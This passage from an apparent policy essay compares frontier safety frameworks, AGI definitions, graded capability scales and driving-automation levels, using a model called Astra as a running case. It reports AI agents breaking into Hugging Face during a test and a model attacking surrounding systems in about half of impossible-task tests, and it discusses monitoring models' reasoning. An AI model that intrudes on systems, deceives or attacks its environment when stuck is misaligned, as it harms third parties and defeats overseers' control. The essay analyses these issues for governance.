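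The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends safeguards, and top management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also treats any test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better elicitation (the effort, tools and set-up used to draw out its best performance) might reveal more.

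Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the company also takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now works differently, with the company making safety recommendations for the whole industry, publishing a roadmap of its own goals, and assessing its models in regular risk reports.

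None of the three companies uses AGI as a trigger. OpenAI's framework mentions AGI in the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but not in any threshold. The thresholds closest to AGI concern AI research. Google DeepMind has a level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or progress sustained at five times the 2024 rate.

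Astra did not reach even the High level for self-improvement, which requires a model to help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of fixing 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days, and OpenAI considered that too low. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was therefore willing to call Astra AGI while the company judged that it fell short of a good engineering assistant. Both could be right, because the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter requires only "most" valuable work. But anyone who took Brockman's words to mean that Astra could replace OpenAI's engineers would have been misled.

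### Two labels for one model

Astra received the "Critical" and "AGI" labels within three days of each other, which makes it possible to compare what each of them changed.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act through software tools. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections, and it now limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The version released on 3 September helped users review and repair code but refused to write programs demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

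OpenAI warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

The AGI statement led to no comparable change. OpenAI had announced the restrictions before Brockman spoke on 3 September, so his remarks could not have caused them. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), links the strengthened protections to the Critical rating and does not mention AGI. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. OpenAI revised the system card several times in September, but the listed changes are corrections, clarifications and information about other products.

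| | "AGI" | "Critical" in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied it | Brockman, speaking for himself | OpenAI, under its framework |
| When | 3 September | 1 September, after a warning on 7 August |
| Definition | None given | Two conditions, in writing since April 2025 |
| Basis | Personal judgement | Benchmarks, expert assessments and outside tests |
| What changed | Nothing in OpenAI's safety documents | Delayed release, stricter security, monitoring, restricted access and blocked functions |

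OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) did not make its guidelines depend on whether any model was AGI. Although it wrote of "a new era" in which developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it presented the guidelines as the result of "current learnings".

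This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Critical rating, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed a two-week pause in some of its training to the break-in, and a longer hold on its largest training run to concerns about both the break-in and Astra. The rating therefore doesn't explain the whole delay, though it did lead to some specific measures, such as the requirement that OpenAI monitor Astra whenever the model uses tools.

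The rating also involved judgement. Astra got a perfect score on one public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. On a new set of 20 recent flaws, it scored 39%, far ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it without giving it any ideas, and it succeeded against both. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

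The threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, so a stricter reader could argue that two successes in OpenAI's laboratory were not enough. That reader would know which words to dispute and which tests to ask for, whereas someone who doubts that Astra is AGI first has to guess what Brockman meant by the term.

### Why danger can come before AGI

A developer that saved its strictest safeguards for AGI could easily apply them too late. Most definitions of AGI require a system to do many things well, but severe harm may require only one strong ability and the means to use it. Because AI abilities develop unevenly, a system could gain a dangerous ability while it is still too weak in other areas to qualify as AGI.

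For example, a future model that shared GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories would not be AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, even if it could hack into a bank. A safety rule that took effect only at AGI would not protect the bank if the model's hacking skills improved before its memory did.

Looser definitions avoid this delay but can trigger safeguards too early. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI had arrived by 2023, almost three years before OpenAI gave any model a Critical rating. A rule based on their definition would have required the strictest safeguards for models that posed much less danger, and developers might have learned to ignore it. Even this definition could be met too late in some cases, because a specialised protein-design system might be dangerous without being general.

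The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues advises governments to choose evidence that suits each decision. Safety and security measures should depend on what systems can do and whether those capabilities change existing risks, for example by helping attackers more than defenders. Policies for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity. A single date for AGI's arrival would be a poor guide to either kind of policy.

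Capability thresholds can also take effect too late. The Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then used for released products would have prevented the incident, but the agents were in a test with some protections removed. A lower threshold would not have helped if the safeguards still didn't cover testing. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

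### What separate thresholds can miss

Capability thresholds treat dangers one at a time, but some risks may come from broad ability combined with autonomy. A model that falls slightly below the High level in every category but can work for weeks without supervision might combine several moderate abilities in ways that no single test measures. If a company ran thousands of copies of it across its business, a fault in the model could affect accounting, software and customer service at the same time. People who worry about AGI often have this kind of system in mind and see its generality as part of the danger.

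OpenAI's framework gives some support to this objection. The company acknowledges that a model that could bypass technical controls and act alone for long periods might undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Yet it treats "long-range autonomy" only as a research category, with no threshold of its own. Under the 2025 text, autonomy leads to an extra safety report only if the model is already High or Critical in one of the three tracked categories, so a very autonomous model that was below High in all three would not need one.

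The framework also leaves out most slow harms, since a tracked risk must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A broadly capable system could put many people out of work, or gradually concentrate power in a few companies, without reaching any of OpenAI's thresholds. A framework for preventing catastrophes need not cover employment policy, but the fact that a model is below its thresholds is no evidence that the model's wider effects will be small.

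A cybersecurity rating alone also does not show how a model behaves or how easily its reasoning can be monitored. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models faced with very hard or impossible tasks would attack surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in about half of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. It also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

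Adding AGI as a trigger would not fill these gaps, because a company would still have to decide which combination of breadth and autonomy was dangerous and how to test for it. It could do this directly by setting a threshold for autonomy or assessing several abilities together, and some companies have begun to. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May and designed to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's work on models that might undermine human control addresses part of the same problem. The objection is a good reason to broaden the thresholds, but "AGI" is still too imprecise to be one of them.

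### Promises a company can change

A precise threshold is of limited use if the company can withdraw the commitment attached to it. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set required protections for each level of capability and called them AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

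One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would build the most advanced models, and the world might be no safer. The new policy includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

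The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI laboratory worthless. He also asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

Anthropic's argument reasonably supports rules that bind every developer, but it is a weaker defence of dropping the pledge. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can cancel the promise at that point, governments and customers cannot rely on it. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revisions can keep a policy up to date, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which promises will last.

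OpenAI's commitments have similar weaknesses. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the published text does not define adequate. In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when the threshold was crossed and when the safeguards were specified, both of which OpenAI decides. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version is known to have appeared before the rating two weeks later.

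Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would be judging its own compliance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 text for not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

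Still, voluntary thresholds can affect what companies do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two in public, maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. No law required OpenAI's delay, which came after a model approached a threshold the company had set more than a year earlier. The two companies had different models and evidence, so the contrast does not show which was safer.

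## Graded scales of AI capability

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings each describe a single dangerous ability. A graded scale of general capability is more ambitious because it divides the whole range from simple programs to superintelligence into ordered levels. People can then say how advanced a system is without first deciding whether it is AGI. Companies, researchers and an intergovernmental organisation have proposed such scales since 2023.

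Every scale has to account for jaggedness, meaning that an AI system can be very good at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. People's abilities are uneven too, but within limits. As Reynolds notes, someone who reasons well about new problems also tends to have a good working memory, so one test result helps predict the others. AI systems don't follow this pattern. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had a perfect score in mathematics but no long-term memory. A single grade therefore leaves out more about a machine than about a person, and whoever designs a scale has to decide how much the weak abilities count.

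### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is a system's performance compared with people. The other separates narrow systems, which do one task or a limited set, from general ones, which handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

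| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online platforms where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays | None |
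| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for a program that writes English means fluent, literate English speakers. Morris and colleagues called the fourth level "Virtuoso" until a revision in September 2025. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI.

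The placements are now history, and so is the "Emerging AGI" verdict that Aguilera Briones reached on this scale from evidence older than Astra.

The names can be misleading because every general system from Level 1 up counts as some kind of AGI. On this scale, OpenAI could have correctly announced in 2023 that ChatGPT was AGI, but most of its audience would have imagined a system at Level 2 or above.

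#### How many tasks are enough

In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues describe what a test should contain but do not provide one. The test would cover a broad set of mental tasks, some of which would require the system to learn a new skill, recognise when it needs help or understand what people are thinking. Testers would keep adding tasks. A system that passed most of them at a given level would be rated at that level for practical purposes.

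But "the majority" could mean 51% or 99%, and Morris and colleagues declined to choose a figure. They expected it to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. They also wrote that a critic can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do but it cannot. Until someone sets a figure, both sides of the argument over Astra could appeal to this scale. Brockman's supporters could point to the many tasks Astra does well, and Marcus to the exceptions.

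A system's grade can also depend on who operates it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, despite getting the number of fingers wrong. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best images. DALL-E 2 keeps the Expert grade because the scale measures what a system could do, but a customer might reasonably care more about the Competent one.

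#### Risks and autonomy

Morris and colleagues attached different risks to different levels. Below Expert AGI, they expected harm to come mainly from human actions, such as misuse. At Expert AGI, they expected systems to make fewer mistakes but more people to lose their jobs, as AI became a workable substitute for staff in more industries. They placed most concerns about human extinction at the top two levels, where a system might outperform the people in charge of it and deceive them.

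This sequence is unreliable because AI systems' abilities are uneven across tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed to be good at hacking and deception, but they didn't need top-percentile performance at most kinds of mental work.

The paper's separate scale of autonomy is more useful here. It describes how people and an AI system divide the work and lists the risks of each arrangement.

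| Autonomy level | Who does the work | Example | Capability likely to make it work | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | A person stays in control and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
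| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating machines as people; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or helps | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread loss of purpose; a weaker belief that people are special |
| 5: Agent | AI works without people | Running errands as a personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

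Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, appears only in the last row, but the same model could work at several autonomy levels. A hospital might let a model summarise patients' notes but forbid it to prescribe drugs. Morris and colleagues stressed that the highest workable level is not always the best one, and gave the example of someone learning to drive, who needs an ordinary car even if self-driving cars are everywhere.

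They also expected full autonomy to work well only at Exceptional AGI or above. Companies didn't wait for anyone to certify that level, and by February 2026 OpenAI had a platform for managing teams of AI agents. This supports keeping autonomy separate from capability, because a regulator who knew only a system's performance level could not tell how much freedom its owner had given it.

Anyone can assign these levels, and the paper sets up no body to certify the results. Morris and colleagues graded the systems of 2023 themselves, including several from their employer. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and even Google DeepMind's safety framework use triggers other than these levels.

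### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale for tracking its own progress towards AGI. The Decoder, drawing on a Bloomberg report, listed five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can make new inventions
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

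A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI was close to reaching the second stage. The list is easy to remember and shows outsiders what OpenAI hoped to build next. But the stages describe different uses of AI rather than increasing levels of a single ability. For example, AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, which is the first stage, but it helps scientists make discoveries, which sounds like the fourth.

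The published descriptions also don't specify a success rate. The AI that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss was attempting the work of a small organisation. Someone could cite the attempt as an early sign of the fifth stage, or cite the loss as proof that the third stage was incomplete.

AGI's place on the scale is unclear. Fortune (2024) asked whether it was the fourth stage, and where superintelligence would go if the scale stopped at five. Altman's remark that inventing new things would be "AGI-like" suggests the fourth, while the Charter's definition seems closer to the fifth.

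OpenAI graded itself on the five stages in 2024, and it had an interest in appearing to advance. No outside decision is known to have depended on the grade. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor the terms it published with Microsoft used the stages.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses nine scales instead of one. Its AI Capability Indicators cover mental, social and physical abilities. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (Level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (Level 5). According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The work took five years.

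The experts used formal tests where they existed and their own judgement where they did not, as was often the case for creativity and social interaction. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, they rated the best AI of November 2024 at Level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated it at Level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

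These nine ratings combine the abilities of different systems to show what AI as a field could do. The Level 3 for creativity rests on AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while the OECD considered language models typical of Level 2. Logistics planners and similar programs supported the rating for problem solving, and robotic arms supported the one for handling objects. A reader who took the ratings as a profile of ChatGPT would therefore credit it with other systems' abilities.

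The ratings fall in a narrow range partly because of how the OECD designed the scales. It put what AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and what remained at the top, so the best systems landed in the middle. The OECD also acknowledges that the scales do not match one another. Language models are not expected to stop inventing facts until Level 5 on the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at Level 3 on the critical thinking scale. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A rating of 3 in vision may therefore not represent the same progress as a 3 in language.

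A system can perform unevenly even within one scale, so the overview requires it to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably. By that standard, language models reached Level 3 for language, although they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along. If the OECD had required every aspect, the models would have stayed at Level 2.

The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be a very demanding definition of AGI, partly because two of the scales concern robots, so a program that matched people at every kind of mental work would not qualify unless it could also handle objects. Levels of AGI, by contrast, leaves physical skills out.

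Governments have more reason to trust grades from the OECD than from a company that sells AI, and the OECD's indicators have had some practical use. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares AI's ratings with the abilities that different occupations require, and treats an occupation as more exposed when the gap is smaller. The gaps were smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in jobs that depend on judgement, understanding other people and taking responsibility. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD says it used the indicators in this work, which then contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

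Both uses are in research and planning. They may influence a ministry's decisions about training or schools, but no duty takes effect when a rating rises from 3 to 4. If a duty did depend on the ratings, their age would be a problem. The November 2024 ratings are almost two years older than Astra, and the OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

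In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, which reports a capability profile, meaning a set of separate scores with no single total. Several people who had worked on Levels of AGI, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, also worked on this one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

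- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers what a system achieves but not how.

Testing would begin with a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers have never seen them and cannot have trained their models on the answers. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The testers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty, and plot the ten results side by side with the uncertainty around each.

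Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas Levels of AGI uses adults skilled at the task. This choice can greatly change a system's percentile, so readers need to know the comparison group to interpret the result. Suppose that one adult in twenty can program. A system that programs slightly worse than all of them would still outperform 95% of the sample, but it would rank last among programmers.

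Tools cause a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system that people use, including its built-in tools, because separating the model from the rest is becoming impractical. They concede that a model could then look more intelligent merely because someone connected it to a search engine, and that a memory test would measure the search engine. At a minimum, they want human participants to have the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues refused to count such aids as memory, so the two tests could give the same assistant very different memory scores.

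A profile does not add strong and weak abilities together, but readers are still tempted to look for a threshold in it. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns: a system below the human median on at least one faculty, a system above the median on all ten, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. They write that a system lagging behind people on even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

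Most adults would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one adult in 1,024 would do so (1/2 multiplied by itself ten times). People's abilities are related, so the true proportion would be higher, though still a minority. A system that passed would therefore be more consistent than a typical person, though its best ability might be unremarkable.

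Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems but no real ones, so their paper contained no results to act on. They considered existing tests insufficient. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. People would want to know about several of these abilities before trusting a system to work alone.

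Even a complete profile would cover only what a system can do, and two systems with identical profiles could behave quite differently when used in a bank. Burnell and colleagues note that safety also depends on what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and they tell anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work.

### Requiring stability as well as breadth

The scales described so far could be applied to a system after one round of tests. Reynolds would also check whether the system's abilities last. Regulators would place a system in one of three tiers only if it had both a high ability score and high stability, and each tier would carry its own duties.

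Reynolds measures stability in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Profile stability measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers wait a few days, take away its tools or reword the questions. Durable learning is the share of newly taught material it retains after one day, three days and a week, in fresh sessions without notes. Error correction measures how much its error rate falls over repeated attempts with feedback, with a penalty whenever the rate rises between attempts. A system whose error rate fell steadily from 80% to 20% would score 0.75, because it had removed three-quarters of its errors.

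The overall stability score is the geometric mean of these three numbers, which is the cube root of their product. A low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A system with 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error correction and 0.2 for durable learning has an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of about 0.55. Reynolds chose this method because being good at correcting mistakes does not make up for forgetting everything by the next day.

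| Tier | Ability score | Overall stability | Extra condition | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after three days | Independent safety audits, outside attempts to make the system misbehave, and published results |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three stability scores above levels set from human results | Limits on deployment, alignment tests and a study of effects on society |

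Developers or outside testers could measure all of this without access to a model's inner workings. Regulators would set the thresholds and assign the tiers. Reynolds presents the numbers as placeholders and advises regulators to wait for results from many models before finalizing them, so the tiers are not yet ready for use in decisions.

The proposal makes good sense as a definition of AGI, since people's abilities usually last from one day to the next. Reynolds also makes the tests hard to cheat on by publishing the kinds of disturbance in advance but choosing the specific disturbances at random.

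The scale works less well as a safety trigger. A system with an ability score of 92%, profile stability of 0.95, error correction of 0.9 and durable learning of only 0.3 would have an overall stability of about 0.64. That is too low even for Tier A, so nobody would have to monitor the system, however much damage it could do within a single session. Its low stability would exempt it from monitoring, even though unpredictable failures could be a reason to supervise it more.

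The tiers would also give developers a reason to seek low scores, to avoid audits and limits on deployment. Reynolds is mainly concerned with developers who inflate their scores. A developer could lower its score by leaving out long-term memory, or by letting customers add it later. Random testing would do little to prevent this, because the model really would lack long-term memory when tested.

Profile stability measures only the pattern of scores, so a system whose ten scores all fell by half under stress would still get a perfect 1. Reynolds recognises this and recommends reporting the overall drop too, but the illustrative tiers set no limit on that drop.

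### One system, three grades

The way a scale combines scores can matter as much as the tests themselves. Suppose testers compare a system with the same group of skilled adults on ten faculties. It scores at the 95th percentile on eight and at the 30th on the other two, perhaps memory and social cognition. To give it a single level, the testers use the thresholds from Levels of AGI, where Competent begins at the 50th percentile and Expert at the 90th.

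| Rule for combining scores | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most faculties must reach the level | Eight of ten are above the 90th percentile | Expert |
| The average must reach the level | (8 × 95 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 82 | Competent |
| Every faculty must reach the level | The lowest is at the 30th percentile | Emerging |

Each row uses the same system, tests and people, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. All three rules have precedents. Morris and colleagues proposed a rule based on a majority of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues add ten equally weighted scores, but a system needs full marks to count as AGI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, has a strict version of the last rule. A system must reach a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for each family is its worst result on any set of tests.

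The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two systems. A second system at the 82nd percentile on all ten faculties would be Competent under every rule. The uneven system would rank higher than this one if only most faculties had to meet a level's threshold, the same if scores were averaged, and lower if every faculty had to meet it. Two companies could therefore cite the same data and each claim to have the more advanced model.

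The rating also depends on smaller choices, such as how "most" is defined. If it meant nine faculties out of ten instead of eight, which would be closer to the very high share that Morris and colleagues had in mind, the uneven system would fall from Expert to Emerging. It would skip Competent because only eight of its faculties reach even the 50th percentile. If the rule counted tasks instead of faculties, the rating would depend on how many memory and social tasks the testers happened to include.

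Averaging percentiles is also complicated because they are rankings, and the difference in ability between the 95th and 99th percentiles is usually much greater than between the 50th and 54th. If ability follows a bell curve, averaging the underlying scores and converting the result back to a percentile gives about 89 instead of 82, which keeps the system at Competent but puts it just short of Expert.

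Developers would respond to whichever rule applied. Raising the eight strong faculties from the 95th to the 99th percentile would lift the system to Exceptional under the "most" rule but leave it at Emerging under the "every" rule. Raising the two weak ones to the 50th percentile would make it Competent under the "every" rule and change nothing under the other two rules. A government that rewarded high grades would therefore influence which abilities companies worked on.

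The right rule for combining scores depends on the decision. An employer who wants a system to run an office alone has good reason to require that it do well in every faculty, since one serious weakness could ruin the work. An economist estimating how many tasks AI could take over might prefer the share of tasks it does well. Neither rule suits a security agency, because a system with one faculty at the 95th percentile may be able to cause harm regardless of its scores on the other nine. If a law imposed duties on "Expert" systems without stating how to combine the scores, the graders would decide which of these concerns the law served.

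## Whether graded scales reduce hype and confusion

Supporters of graded scales expect them to make public discussion of AI more accurate. They reason that people tend to argue over a yes-or-no label like "AGI" or use it for marketing, whereas anyone who assigns a level has to say which ability they mean and how good the system is at it. If they are right, people who hear about levels should form more accurate beliefs, and governments should be better able to time their rules.

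*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* supports this reasoning by comparing AGI to cars. Morris and colleagues wrote that standard levels of driving automation had allowed "clear discussions of policy and progress", and they saw the same value in levels of AGI. Cars are a useful test because researchers have measured how drivers understand driver-assistance systems, and regulators have had years to respond to how these systems are advertised.

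### Whether the yes-or-no label is to blame

AI companies have strong reasons to misuse the label. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025) that company leaders had promised AGI within a few years. Declaring that AGI has arrived could support a company's valuation, win customers and attract staff. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that even the promise of AGI tilts debates about how AI affects society.

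But sellers can misuse levels too. According to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, carmakers in China advertised driver assistance as "L2+", "L2+++" and even "L2.99999…" to suggest that a Level 2 system was almost Level 3. A five-level scale still requires a yes-or-no judgment at each of its four boundaries, and a company may want to make that judgment in its own favour. As the World Health Organization's reform of its alerts showed, an extra level helps only if it covers the cases people find hard to decide.

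Levels can settle disputes that are only about the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues placed existing definitions on their scale, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, several others at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's Charter at the level now named Exceptional. Two people arguing over whether Astra is AGI might find that they agree about its abilities but had different levels in mind. Both would have to know the scale, though, and most people who read a headline won't know it.

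### Which ability, and how good

A level on this scale gives a percentile, which shows how good a system is. It is much less clear which ability the speaker means, since "Competent AGI" covers most mental tasks without naming any. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, credit the scale with supporting more nuanced discussion. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to its treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Combining those with five levels of performance gives 25 possible grades, which are more informative but harder to remember.

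The same number means different things on different scales. Level 3 is "Expert" in Levels of AGI and "Agents" in OpenAI's five stages. In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) it is "Ultimate AGI", which improves itself without human help, and in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) it is only "Baby AGI". *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) rates robots from L1 to L5, the same labels used for automated driving. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model had reached Level 3 without its audience knowing what the model could do.

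The car industry largely avoided this problem by settling on one standard. A government could likewise adopt a single AI scale, but until one does, anyone who gives a level also has to name the scale.

### What drivers understand

The standard for cars, J3016, comes from the engineering organisation SAE International. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains how the standard's six levels divide the work of driving, and the table simplifies that explanation.

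| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or steps in briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road and supervise at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
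| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether people could understand these levels. In July 2018 they surveyed 292 experienced drivers online, showing 111 the SAE names and definitions and 181 simpler ones that the researchers had written. For each of the six types of car, respondents read the definition and chose which of four tasks they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They got one point for each task they classified correctly.

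The average score was 2.77 out of 4, which Seppelt and colleagues called low to moderate understanding. Someone ticking boxes at random would have averaged 2. People did best at the ends of the scale, where either the driver or the car does nearly everything. The simpler wording produced significantly better scores for two of the six types, worse scores for two, and no clear difference for the other two.

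The lowest scores were for the simpler description of a car that drives itself only in some conditions, such as on highways. Even the best of three names for it averaged 1.62, worse than guessing. This may be partly because the question did not specify whether the car was on a highway, so people could reasonably have answered that they would have to drive. But real drivers also have to keep track of whether they are on a highway.

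Seppelt and colleagues concluded that two words, "driving" and "riding", might serve the public better than six levels. They did not test that idea, and their respondents were volunteers with an average age of over 60. Their survey showed that many people misunderstand levels even with the definitions in front of them. However, it compared one set of six levels with another, so it cannot show whether levels work better than a yes-or-no label.

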